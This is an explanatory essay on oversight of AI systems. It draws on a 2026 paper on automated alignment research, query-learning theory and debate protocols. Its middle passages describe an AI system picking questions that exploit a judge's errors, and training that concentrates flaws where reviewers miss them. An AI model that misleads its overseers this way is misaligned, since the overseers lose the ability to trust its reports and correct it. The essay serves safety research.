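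*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers AI agents that research whether the next generation of AI is safe. In most sciences, later experiments expose mistakes that reviewers missed. Here the later experiment would be releasing the new system, which could be catastrophic if the safety assessment was wrong. The paper also points out that current oversight methods, including debate, assume that a single person can judge each small question correctly, although experts will disagree on some of those questions.

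The most important difference is in the last row of the table. Query learning protects an honest learner from a bad teacher, but oversight must also protect the teacher from a learner that chooses misleading questions. When the triage nurse wrongly said yes about 1011, the interviewer was following the algorithm and would have been glad to discover the mistake. An AI system that gains from getting a false rule approved has an incentive to ask about 1011 because the nurse gets it wrong, and to avoid any question that would reveal the error. The query-learning guarantees do not cover this case because they assume that the learner follows the algorithm.

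An AI system can come to mislead its judges without intending to. Suppose it writes 1,000 reports, of which 100 contain a serious flaw, and the reviewers catch 90 of those. They approve the 900 sound reports and 10 flawed ones, and training makes the system more likely to write reports like the 910 they approved. The flaws that survive are those the reviewers missed, so we can't assume they will catch 90% in the next round. Bowkis and colleagues expect this selection to concentrate an AI system's mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to notice them. Some of the mistakes may also be unlike any that people make, so reviewers would not know to look for them.

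One defence is to stop the system from choosing the questions. Goldman and colleagues' method for read-once formulas uses a list of random cases that the interviewer can draw up in advance, so the learner can't influence what is asked. An overseer could likewise have people check a random sample of a system's work. But a random sample will usually miss a rare, serious flaw. Debate was meant to find such flaws with little human checking by letting Bob point to them, which requires letting the debaters influence which question the judge sees. In prover-estimator debate, one AI system breaks a claim into parts and another estimates how likely each part is to be true. AISI lists as an open problem whether the estimator could block questions that exploit systematic human bias before they reach the judge.
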